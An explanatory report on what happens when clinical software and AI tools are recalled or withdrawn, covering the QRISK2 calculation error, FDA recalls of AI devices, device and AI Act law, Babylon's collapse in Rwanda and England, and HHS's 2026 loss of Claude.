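The MHRA said that a limited number of patients were affected and that the risk to them was low. TPP put the number at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, and in 2017 Pulse reported a later estimate of close to 300,000. It was odd to call that many patients a limited number. The description of the risk as low was more defensible, because most of the scores were only slightly wrong and TPP expected each practice to have only a "handful" of patients whose score had crossed a treatment threshold.

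TPP produced lists with each patient's old score and a newly calculated one. NHS England asked GPs to review four groups in this order:

| Priority | Treatment now | Old score | New score | What may have gone wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or more, or a condition that calls for statins anyway | A high-risk patient missed out on statins |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% | A patient at moderate risk missed out on statins |
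| 3 | Statin | 10% or more | Below 10% | The patient may not have needed statins |
| 4 | High blood pressure, no medication for it | Below 20% | 20% or more | The patient missed out on blood pressure treatment |

Because TPP had calculated the new scores from current data, they could not show which patients had received the wrong treatment as a result of the error. A patient who was 58 at the first calculation might now be 64, and age alone could have pushed the score over the threshold. NHS England told GPs to base treatment on the new score, which was a sensible way to decide what a patient needed in 2016. But Grant Ingrams, a GP on the doctors' union's IT committee, told Pulse that GPs would also have to ask whether they would have made a different decision at the time.

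Patients already on statins were the hardest to reassess. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so a new score of 8% could mean either that the patient had never needed the drug or that it was working. NHS England advised GPs to tell these patients that their correct untreated score was unknown. Patients could stay on the statin or try stopping it, with a new calculation every year.

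To find out which decisions had been wrong, TPP would have had to run the corrected calculator on each patient's data as they stood on the day of the original score. That check requires a stored copy of the inputs, the output and the version of the software that produced it. SystmOne had kept the old scores, and TPP could not have drawn up the lists without them. A record of which patients' data had been typed in by hand would also have helped, because their scores were unaffected. These records matter even more for a machine-learning tool that its supplier retrains periodically, because nobody can reproduce its earlier outputs without the old version.

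Some patients had changed practices since their scores were calculated. The NHS's information centre traced them and sent their new practices the old and new scores, in two batches in June 2016. It could trace them because the NHS gives every patient a number that stays the same wherever they register. An American hospital would find it much harder to trace patients who had moved to another health system.

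About half of the affected practices had not opened their lists when NHS England raised the matter with the doctors' union, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. The dispute was partly over who would pay for the work. TPP eventually agreed to contribute £6.50 per patient, up to £1.95 million in total. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices that joined the scheme had to check each record and tell the patient the plan by 31 May 2017, and start any new treatment by 31 October, 18 months after TPP had identified the errors.

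No one seems to have published a count of how many patients changed treatment, or of how many heart attacks and strokes correct scores might have prevented. Practices had to declare how many patients they had reviewed and how many needed a consultation, so NHS England could have given at least a partial answer. For a rough estimate of the harm, suppose that five patients per practice had crossed a threshold and half of them had missed out on statins, which makes 6,500 people. If their ten-year risk was 12%, statins would have cut it by a quarter and they went without for three years, the error would have caused about 60 heart attacks and strokes. Each patient's added risk would have been less than one in 100. The total would be lower if some of them would have declined statins anyway.

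William Beeby, a GP on the union's prescribing committee, worried that people who heard about the error would stop taking their statins. The MHRA told patients to keep taking their medicines, since a wrong score did not mean the prescription was wrong.

### Recalls of AI devices in the United States

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had at least one recall. They accounted for 182 recall events, because the researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number separately and some devices had many.

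| Cause, according to the manufacturer | Recall events | Units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share that earlier research reported for all devices cleared the same way. Only 3.4% of the 950 AI devices had a recall that early. But a hospital that buys a newly cleared tool does so when a recall is most likely, and often before it has settled on a fallback.

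Nearly all these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The process does not require a trial on patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Large companies may also find and report more faults because they sell more units and have bigger quality departments. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

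A later study makes the link between recalls and missing validation look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, half of them within 15 months of authorization. The raw figures fit Lee and colleagues' finding: manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. In a model that adjusted for many other features, devices whose public documents did not make clear whether a study had been done had a 39% higher recall rate, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

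That model may understate the importance of testing, because it adjusted for whether users or manufacturers had already reported problems with the device. If poor testing leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to a recall, adjusting for the problems removes part of the effect of poor testing. Neither study can settle the question, because manufacturers who skip clinical studies probably also differ from the others in ways that a database doesn't record.

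Hardware made a larger difference in the study by Ren and colleagues. Recalls affected 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Standalone software may be safer because it has no battery or casing to fail, but manufacturers can also easily fix it without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so the figures are missing an unknown number of faults.

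### Recalls that leave the tool in place

Software recalls are often *corrections*, in which the manufacturer repairs the product or changes its instructions where it is installed. Ren and colleagues found few AI devices that manufacturers had formally taken off the market. A hospital may therefore go through a recall without having to stop using the device or switch to its fallback.

Corrections can take a long time. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still open when their study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A hospital with no inventory of its AI tools may not know that one of them is under an open recall.

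Even a quick correction can leave many past cases to review. Philips runs a service for people who wear a heart monitor at home. Its Monitoring Service Application receives their electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and sends events to technicians, who review them and report to the doctor who ordered the monitoring. The FDA's notices mention an algorithm that identifies abnormal rhythms but do not call the product AI. The fault lay in the software's configuration.

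From July 2022 to July 2024, one analysis step was switched off, and some recordings never reached a technician. They included episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and of heart block, in which signals fail to pass properly through the heart. Some of these episodes met the criteria for alerting the doctor, but no alert went out. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reports of injury and two of death related to the fault. Such reports do not prove that the fault caused the harm, and they leave out cases that nobody connected to it. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

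Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, five months after the last affected recordings. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) lists about 130,000 units, presumably patients' monitoring periods, and 41,282 customers, all served by one copy of the software. Philips could therefore correct the fault for everyone at once, but one wrong setting had also affected the whole country. Customers were unlikely to notice the fault, because doctors normally take the absence of an alert as good news.

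Philips (2025) emphasised that it had found the problem itself, that the service was working normally again and that nobody had to return a device or update its software. Doctors still had to log on to a website, look through a list of their patients and choose whose recordings Philips should process again. Philips then posted a report of anything new, but did not use its routine alert channels, even for events it now classed as urgent. It also left doctors to tell the patients.

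Philips had kept the original recordings, so it could establish what the technicians should have seen, whereas TPP could not do the equivalent for many of the patients on statins. But the design of Philips's look-back was weaker, because it let doctors choose all, some or none of their patients, while NHS England gave GPs an order of priority. A doctor who did not log on to the Philips website would also learn nothing from it. The recall was still open in April 2026.

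### Who can order a withdrawal

A hospital can normally stop using a tool at any time, as Michigan did. The law matters when the hospital does not know about a fault, or when a supplier would prefer to leave the product in use. In the United States, the European Union and Great Britain, the manufacturer must act first, and the regulator can intervene.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
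| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Usually starts a recall voluntarily; must report most corrections and removals that reduce a health risk to the FDA within ten working days | Must correct, withdraw or recall a device that does not comply with the law, and report serious incidents and safety corrections | Must monitor devices in use and report serious incidents and safety corrections to the MHRA |
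| Regulator | The FDA can order a manufacturer to stop distribution and tell users to stop using a dangerous device, and can then order a recall | National authorities can require correction, withdrawal or recall, and can impose it if the manufacturer does not comply | The MHRA can restrict or suspend supply, and the government can organise a recall itself |
| Hospital | Must report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer | Duties depend on national law; EU law tells governments to encourage reporting | Should report problems to the MHRA; the care regulator can act against providers that ignore a national safety alert |

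The FDA has a strong power to order a recall, but it must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death, and offer the manufacturer a hearing. Manufacturers nearly always act before the FDA orders a recall, as Philips did. The reporting duty in the last row covers hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices, which probably make up many of Philips' 41,282 customers.

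In European law, "withdrawal" has a narrower meaning than it usually has in hospitals. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the European Union's main law on medical devices, a withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching more customers, and a recall gets it back from those who already have it. A hospital may therefore still be free to use its own copy of a device that has been "withdrawn" in Europe. It will find instructions for that copy in the field safety notice, the letter a manufacturer must send to users when it corrects a safety problem.

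Northern Ireland follows the EU's device law, so the MHRA enforces two sets of rules. Great Britain tightened its rules in June 2025 by making the duty to monitor devices after sale more detailed. Faulty software can be simpler to withdraw from use than a faulty implant, because the supplier may be able to disable it centrally. When the MHRA issued its order to TPP in 2016, TPP could disable the calculator in every practice this way.

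### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

The EU also has a general AI law, the AI Act, which will eventually place duties on hospitals themselves. An organisation using a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Suppliers must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Only one of the standards had appeared by October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher has since updated.

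| Date | Rules that start to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to make clear to people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026; new bans on sexual imagery |
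| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency calls and pricing health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices |

In December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require a hospital to suspend a dangerous diagnostic tool, though device law still applies to the tool's manufacturer. The main duty the Act already places on an ordinary hospital is to support its staff's understanding of AI, and the 2026 changes weakened this duty. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must take measures to develop this knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The duty concerns the use of AI systems, so a hospital can meet it without checking whether its staff could do the work without them.

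Many tools now in use may stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2028. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and both their suppliers and the authorities using them must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could keep using an old, unchanged tool without ever coming under the duty to suspend.

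The AI Act's treatment of medical devices could change again. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed revising the device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes the plan to move medical devices to a part of that list where few of the Act's articles apply directly. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery there but left medical devices where they were. The amendments do let the Commission switch off individual AI Act requirements where device law already gives at least equal protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

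### Tools outside device law

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker intends it to do. In the EU, software for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients is generally a device. Software that only manages rosters or bills is not a device, and neither is a general-purpose product, even if doctors use it at work. British law applies a similar test. A language model sold for writing and research can therefore be used clinically without any of the recall duties that applied to QRISK2.

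A further exemption in American law, which Congress passed in 2016, covers some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. Suppliers and the FDA sometimes disagree about which products are exempt, and Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. The 950 devices in the study by Lee and colleagues include none of these exempt products, so recall statistics do not measure how often they fail.

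Hospitals also build their own tools. European device law exempts these from most of its requirements if the hospital does not supply them to anyone else and no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. The hospital must still review its experience with the tool and correct any problems. In a recall, it does the manufacturer's job, including the look-back, so it has to keep the old inputs, outputs and versions itself.

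A hospital may never hear about a fault in an exempt product from a commercial supplier. Device law does not require the supplier to send a safety notice or a list of affected patients, so the hospital depends on the supplier's goodwill or on a contract that requires it to notify users.

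## The collapse of Babylon in Rwanda and England

A contract can oblige a supplier to warn customers about faults and keep a service running, but a supplier that has run out of money may be unable to do either. Babylon, a British digital health company, failed in August 2023 while it was treating patients in two public health systems. In England, another company bought its clinical business, and about 100,000 NHS patients kept their service. Babylon's phone service in Rwanda had about 2.5 million registered users. It stopped in September, and more than two years later its successor was still being designed. Nurses and doctors gave most of Babylon's care, although it presented itself as an AI company. Rwanda mainly lost a call centre and the systems that connected it to patients, pharmacies and insurers.

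### Software, nurses and doctors

Ali Parsa founded Babylon in 2013, according to BusinessCloud, and argued that AI could make primary care cheaper and easier to get. The company developed a symptom checker and a triage tool, and also ran medical services with its own clinicians. Its best-known service in England was GP at Hand, which let NHS patients see a GP through an app or in person.

The Rwandan service, Babyl, opened in 2016. Telemedicine ABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, a sales page by former members of the Babyl team, describes how it worked. Only about one in ten Rwandans had a smartphone, so patients dialled *811# on any mobile phone and used a text menu to register and book an appointment. A nurse phoned back, asked about their symptoms, and then sent them to a clinic or arranged a call with a senior nurse or doctor. Patients received prescriptions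 and test orders as codes by text message and took them to a pharmacy or laboratory, often inside a public health centre, where a Babyl agent was supposed to help them.

Babylon added AI to this process late. Amref's *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas* (2019) describes a nurse assessing a patient by phone before the doctor called. A year later, MobiHealthNews' *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government* reported that an AI triage tool would follow within months. The tool did not reach the call centre until December 2021, according to Digital Health's *Babylon launches AI-powered triage tool in Rwanda* (2021). It gave nurses questions to ask, collected the answers and helped them choose where to send the patient. World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* describes its use in Rwanda as a pilot.

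Babyl therefore ran for about five years without AI triage and for less than two years with it. If the tool alone had failed, the nurses could probably have gone back to asking their own questions. Nobody found out whether they could, because they lost their jobs when the software shut down.

*Telemedicine implementation and healthcare utilization in Rwanda* (Rubuga, Absolomon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of who handled the consultations. Of the 3,899,788 consultations analysed between 2019 and September 2023, triage nurses managed 44%, senior nurses 26% and general practitioners 30%.

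### How the company failed

Babylon grew quickly without making a profit. It had an operating loss of $369.8 million in 2022 on revenue of $1.1 billion, allAfrica reported, and at the end of March 2023 it had $77.7 million in cash. At its 2022 rate of loss, about $1 million a day, that would have lasted 11 weeks, although some of the loss was probably accounting charges rather than cash. One of its creditors supported the company's plan to leave the stock market and combine with MindMaze, a Swiss maker of digital therapies.

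| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| End of June | The New York Stock Exchange suspends trading in Babylon's shares and delists the company |
| Early August | The deal with MindMaze collapses |
| 7 August | Rwanda's health minister meets the head of Babyl to draw up a contingency plan |
| 9 August | Two American subsidiaries file for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and sells its assets |
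| 30 August | Administrators confirm that they have taken charge of the British holding company and the AI division; eMed, an American company, buys the British clinical business |
| About 7 September | Babyl stops work in Rwanda |

Healthcare Dive reported that each American filing listed liabilities between $100 million and $500 million. The filings did not cover the Rwandan business, but that business could not continue for long without its parent. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* attributes Babyl's closure to the parent company's financial difficulties.

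### The ten-year agreement and the halt in Rwanda

Three and a half years earlier, the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020) had announced a ten-year partnership between the government and Babyl to offer phone consultations nationwide. Members of the public insurance schemes could use the service and make any co-payment by mobile money. The government expected Babyl to relieve crowded health centres and, over time, to compile electronic medical records for a large part of the population.

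The largest insurance scheme covers more than 84% of Rwandans and paid for three quarters of the consultations that Rubuga and colleagues analysed. By 2023 Babyl was providing up to 4,000 consultations a day. Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Medium Matters* that Babyl accounted for almost 10% of all outpatient consultations in Rwanda during their fieldwork in 2022 and early 2023.

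Babyl apparently still depended on its parent despite this income. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, 2026) describes Babyl's financing as dependent on donors. A commenter on *Babyl Paradox* (Vota, 2025), who appears to have worked for the service, blamed the parent's early debts and said the Rwandan business should have been able to stand alone. He also thought telemedicine was hard to sustain without middle-income customers.

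The government had some warning. The health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, met Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, on 7 August, a month before the service stopped. Babyl employed more than 600 people, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). Byamukama said that Babyl was looking for investors or a partner and that clinicians were still taking calls from Monday to Saturday. The ministry said it was discussing how to continue the service and advised people to "always seek prompt treatment in the nearest health facilities". After the calls stopped, allAfrica reported that the ministry was giving the same advice and still promising to announce the result of the talks.

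To keep Babyl open, the ministry would have had to pay the staff and keep the phone menus, prescription codes and insurance checks working. An escrow deposit might have provided the software, but not the wages. Instead, the ministry sent patients back to the clinics, an older system that still worked well. Rwanda had 505 health centres and more than 1,700 smaller health posts, and most people already had insurance that covered visits to them.

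Clinicians in Rwanda also remained able to practise without Babyl. It typically employed them part-time, and 108 of the 130 telemedicine providers whom Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues surveyed also saw patients in person. The closure ended their call-centre hours, but most could go on examining patients in clinics.

Irembo, a Rwandan company that runs an online portal for government services, took over Babyl's operations in 2023, according to Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues. The consultations did not resume. In December 2025 Irembo was advertising for a software architect to design the technical foundation of a national telemedicine platform (AfroCareers, *5 Job Positions at Irembo*, 2025). Furere and colleagues, one of whom works for Irembo, wrote in April 2026 that the system was still being redesigned. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues also write that Babyl's share of outpatient consultations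 had risen to 25% by 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the service having stopped in September 2023.

Meanwhile, the health ministry has been introducing e-Ubuzima, a records system for public health facilities. Patients can use it to find a doctor and book a visit, according to TechCabal's *Rwanda hopes to ditch paper health records by December with e-Ubuzima rollout*. That may shorten queues, but Babyl had let patients avoid many of those visits.

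### What patients lost

Going back to the clinics meant slower care and, for some illnesses, worse care. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues tested this between June 2022 and February 2023 by training 131 people to pose as patients, using scripts for malaria or a common cold. These people made 1,071 calls to Babyl and 1,461 visits to 81 randomly chosen health facilities. Most comparisons of this kind can be skewed because people who choose to phone may be less ill than those who travel to a clinic. This study avoided that problem by sending the same cases to both services.

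For malaria, the researchers counted care as correct if the clinician ordered a malaria test, and Babyl and the clinics did equally well. For a cold, correct care meant ordering no unnecessary tests or medicines. Babyl's clinicians did this nearly 30 percentage points more often than clinic staff, about three times the clinic rate. Callers waited over an hour less than clinic patients and paid about 20% less for malaria and 40% less for a cold.

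AI triage had already begun before the study, but the researchers attribute the better results mainly to consulting by phone. Clinicians in a quiet call centre found it easier to communicate and felt less pressure to agree to requests. When the pretend patients asked for an unnecessary antibiotic in a clinic, their chance of getting it rose by 18 percentage points in the malaria cases and 7 in the cold cases. Asking over the phone made no difference. The telemedicine staff also had more training, but the results held when the researchers adjusted for this. A common cold gets better by itself, so Babyl's closure probably harmed patients' health less than the large difference in correct care might suggest. More unnecessary antibiotics would still do harm, because they encourage resistant bacteria.

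People in rural areas told Furere and colleagues that each trip they avoided saved them 2,000 to 3,000 Rwandan francs, or about $1.90 to $2.86. Rwanda's annual output per person is about $1,000, or $2.74 a day, so one trip could cost roughly a day's average income. Women in particular valued being able to ask about sensitive problems in private.

Vota writes that a fifth of the population lost digital care overnight. That is roughly the share who had registered, but only about half of the 2 million people registered by August 2020 had sought care through the service. Furere and colleagues found that all the participants over 50 had needed an agent's help to register, and 5 of the 12 health centres they studied had no agent. The closure therefore mostly affected younger people with their own phones, who could probably reach a clinic more easily than the people Babyl had failed to serve.

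Patients who returned to a health centre could not count on their records being there. Clinic staff told Furere and colleagues that they had no access to Babyl's consultation notes and often didn't know what its doctors had prescribed. The former team says on its sales page that notes were sent with each referral, but the clinic staff's account is more reliable because they would have received those notes. Babyl's system had never been properly connected to the clinics' own, so the clinics could carry on without it, but Babyl's patients had to explain their medical histories again.

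### Did clinics become busier?

Rubuga and colleagues provide the only published estimate of how the closure affected clinics. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates the effect of an event when there is no comparison group. Researchers fit a trend to the monthly figures from before the event and extend it to predict what would have happened without it. They then look for a sudden jump or drop in the figures (a change in level) and for a change in how fast they rise or fall (a change in slope).

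Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients with coughs in January, and the number has been falling by ten a month. A phone service opens in February, and the clinic sees 800 patients that month instead of the expected 990, so the level has dropped by 190. If the number then stays at 800, the slope has changed from minus ten to zero, which is a change of plus ten a month even though the number of patients never rises.

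The study covers five common conditions at Rwandan health facilities from 2015 to 2024. It reports these drops when Babyl began nationwide service in 2019:

| Condition | Drop in cases at launch | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respiratory infections | 1,055 | 1,011 to 1,098 |
| Malaria | 246 | 234 to 258 |
| Gastritis | 137 | 127 to 146 |
| Urinary tract infections | 114 | 105 to 124 |

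The researchers report that cases increased after the closure, by one a month for gastritis, diarrhoea and urinary tract infections and by up to ten a month for respiratory infections. They interpret this as patients returning to the clinics. The figures do not support this interpretation well, although it is reasonable to expect that patients would return.

It is unclear whether the study's case numbers are national totals or averages per facility. The study's supplement, *Interrupted time series regression for respiratory infections*, describes them as monthly case counts in health facilities and gives a starting level of 1,397 for January 2015, which is far too low for a national total. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues put malaria at about a million cases a year and 5% of new outpatient consultations, and respiratory disease at 30%. That implies about 500,000 respiratory consultations a month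 across Rwanda, or 990 for each health centre if the health centres handled them all. The starting level is therefore most likely an average for one facility.

If the figures are per health centre, the drop at launch is too large for Babyl to have caused. In the supplement, the drop for respiratory infections is 899 cases, which across 505 health centres would be about 454,000 fewer cases a month. That is more than six times the 68,000 consultations a month that Babyl averaged for all conditions combined. If the figures were national totals instead, the drop would be less than 0.2% of respiratory consultations, too small for anyone at a clinic to notice.

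The supplement's other estimates point to the same difficulty:

| Part of the model | Estimate for respiratory infections |
| --- | --- |
| Starting level | 1,397 cases |
| Monthly trend | 10.7 fewer cases each month |
| Change in level with Babyl | 899 fewer cases |
| Change in slope "after intervention" | 10.3 more cases each month |
| Lockdown | 52 more cases |
| COVID-19 pandemic | 62 fewer cases |

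With a decline of 10.7 a month, the starting level of 1,397 would have fallen to about 883 by January 2019. Subtracting 899 gives a prediction of −16 cases. Either the researchers defined the time periods in a less obvious way, or a straight line does not describe these data.

The narrow confidence intervals are also suspicious. Ten years of national data would give only 120 monthly totals, which would rarely produce such precise estimates, so the researchers probably entered each facility's monthly count separately. Counts from the same facility resemble one another, and if the model doesn't fully account for this, the results will look more certain than they are.

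COVID-19 makes the effect of Babyl harder to isolate. The pandemic reached Rwanda in March 2020 and overlapped with most of Babyl's years as a national service. Masks and lockdowns reduced infections, and fear of the virus kept some people away from clinics. The model in the supplement adjusts for COVID-19 cases, lockdowns and the pandemic period, but its estimate that lockdowns increased respiratory cases is the opposite of what one would expect. The drop of 1,055 in the abstract and the drop of 899 in the supplement must come from different versions of the model, because their confidence intervals do not overlap, so the choice of model alone changes the result by about 15%.

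The estimates for the period after closure matter most for judging the withdrawal, but they are the least reliable. The supplement has a single change in slope "after intervention" and no separate term for the closure. If the researchers measured this change from the launch, it began in 2019 and cannot show what happened when Babyl stopped. If they measured it from the closure, they had at most 16 months of data. In either case, adding 10.3 to a trend of minus 10.7 leaves respiratory cases still falling slightly, so the positive number does not mean that more patients came.

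Other trends could also look like patients returning to the clinics. *District-level ecological analysis of the association between stunting and infectious diseases*, a study of young children, reports that malaria cases fell from 2020 to 2023 and rose modestly in 2024. Babyl did not treat young children, so its closure cannot explain that rise. If malaria followed the same course among adults, some of the increase that Rubuga and colleagues attribute to returning patients would have happened anyway. Respiratory infections fell slightly in 2024, when returning patients should have raised the figures.

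A fairer test would compare health centres where many local people had used Babyl with those where few had. If the closure sent patients back to health centres, visits should have risen more after September 2023 where use had been high. The data probably exist, since Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues and Furere and colleagues both chose health centres partly by how heavily people nearby used the service.

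Until someone does this, Babyl's call volume gives a more believable estimate of the extra work. If all 4,000 daily callers had gone to a health centre instead, each of the 505 centres would have seen about eight more patients a day. But some callers would have stayed at home or gone straight to a pharmacy, and others were already visiting a health centre to collect medicines that Babyl prescribed. Eight more patients could noticeably lengthen the queue at a small rural centre, but the health system as a whole could probably absorb them.

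### What the interviews can explain

Furere and colleagues held 20 group discussions and 32 interviews with 192 people in total, including regular users, people who had stopped using Babyl, people who had never registered, clinic staff and Babyl agents. Patients liked the convenience but struggled with registration and poor phone networks. Clinic staff complained that medicines were out of stock when Babyl's patients came to collect them, and that the service worked alongside theirs without being part of it. The researchers conclude that such problems contributed to Babyl's closure.

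Their data cannot show that, because they collected it between October 2022 and January 2023, before anyone had announced the closure. Participants could describe only using Babyl or working with it, not the decision to stop. The researchers describe the halt as a pause for redesign, but it came a week after the British parent went into administration. Besides the researcher at Irembo, which is building the successor, the team included an employee of Rwanda's social security board, which administers public insurance. Both organisations have an interest in presenting the halt as a chance to improve the service.

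The interviews may still help to explain why nobody rescued Babyl in time. Health centre staff who saw the service as extra work had little reason to campaign for it, and investors might have hesitated to back a business that needed paid agents in hundreds of places. But Babyl was still giving thousands of consultations a day when its parent collapsed. Without the insolvency, it might have continued for years with the faults that Furere and colleagues describe.

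### How English patients kept their service

The administrators of Babylon's British companies found a buyer immediately. *Online healthcare company Babylon places two units into administration* (Davies, 2023) reported that eMed bought the clinical business, including GP at Hand and its 100,000 NHS patients. Sifted's *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (2023) also reported the sale but said it did not include GP at Hand.

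Both reports may be partly right. GP at Hand was formally an NHS general practice, and the holder of an NHS practice contract cannot simply sell it. Hagen reported in *Babylon Health sells majority of UK assets to eMed* that eMed bought a company called Babylon Healthcare Services Limited. eMed could have acquired the company that ran the app and supplied the clinicians while the NHS contract stayed with the practice. For patients, the service continued under a new owner.

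It is less clear what happened to the AI. Sifted reported that the symptom checker and triage tools were part of Babylon Partners, one of the two companies in administration, while BusinessCloud reported that eMed had bought that division too. Even without the symptom checker, patients who could still book an appointment would have kept the most important part of the service. The English case, like the Rwandan one, therefore provides little evidence about how staff manage when a service loses only its AI tool.

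Babylon had also supplied technology to English hospitals, and in 2021 Digital Health listed NHS trusts in Birmingham, Wolverhampton and Berkshire among Babylon's customers. By 2022 the company was losing NHS contracts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Babylon Health went from $2B to bankrupt*, and TechRound names the Wolverhampton contract as one of them. Hospitals whose contracts ended then lost Babylon's technology a year before the insolvency. Their doctors, clinics and records did not depend on the company's survival, so the loss was probably more like retiring an ordinary software product than like the closure in Rwanda.

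The two national services differed in ways that affected both the chance of a rescue and the harm if none came:

| | Babyl in Rwanda | GP at Hand in England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | About 2.5 million registered, many of whom never used it | About 100,000 on the practice's list |
| Place in their care | An extra option besides the local health centre | Their only NHS general practice |
| Funding | Public insurance, co-payments and donors | NHS payments, mostly a yearly sum for each patient on the list |
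| New operator | Irembo took over operations in 2023 but did not resume consultations | eMed bought the clinical business during the insolvency |
| Care without a new operator | Health centres | Other general practices, after patients had registered with them |

The most direct reason English patients noticed so little is that eMed bought the business. If it had not, GP at Hand would have needed a new supplier within days. A legal duty to provide general practice does not keep a particular app running, and a practice with a secure NHS contract can still lose the contractor that answers its patients' messages.

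The registered list probably helped to attract that buyer. The NHS pays practices for each registered patient, whether or not the patient makes an appointment, so eMed could expect a steady income. The deal also included private work, such as a partnership with the health insurer Bupa. Babyl had far more users, but most had low incomes, and a new owner would have had to pay hundreds of staff from insurance payments and donations. Byamukama had looked for investors but had not secured a rescue by the time the calls stopped.

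The state's duty would have mattered most if the sale had failed. The NHS must arrange general practice for everyone in England, so its local bodies would have had to find another operator for GP at Hand or move its patients elsewhere. An average English practice has about 10,000 patients, so closing GP at Hand would have been like closing ten at once. Rwanda's government had also made sure that people had somewhere to go, but patients there could walk into a health centre without registering again, so in that respect Rwanda was better prepared than England to lose Babylon.

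## The US health department's removal of Claude in 2026

In March 2026, staff at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lost access to the AI assistant Claude because the president ordered every federal agency to stop using products from its supplier, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the military. The loss had nothing to do with how well Claude worked or, unlike at Babylon, with the supplier's finances. HHS staff went without Claude for about five weeks. They could use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini instead, but they had almost no time to move their work.

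### A second assistant for a dollar

HHS includes the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks disease outbreaks. Most HHS staff regulate, fund or advise, and relatively few treat patients. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to draft documents, answer questions and write computer code. Users type requests, known as prompts.

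The department gave all its staff Claude in December 2025, two months after ChatGPT. According to Alder's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*, the deputy secretary encouraged employees to use either one, or to ask both the same question and compare the answers. He also told them there were few restrictions on what information they could enter, so they could use Claude for real work, not just experiments.

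Anthropic charged each agency $1 for the year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The second assistant cost HHS almost nothing and served as insurance against losing the first, though HHS probably didn't think of it that way.

Most staff had also had Claude for less than three months when they lost it. Few people would forget how to summarise a report in that time, and few managers would have cut posts because of the tool. Staff could therefore still do most tasks the old way, which is rarely possible when a department has used a tool for years.

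### The dispute and the order

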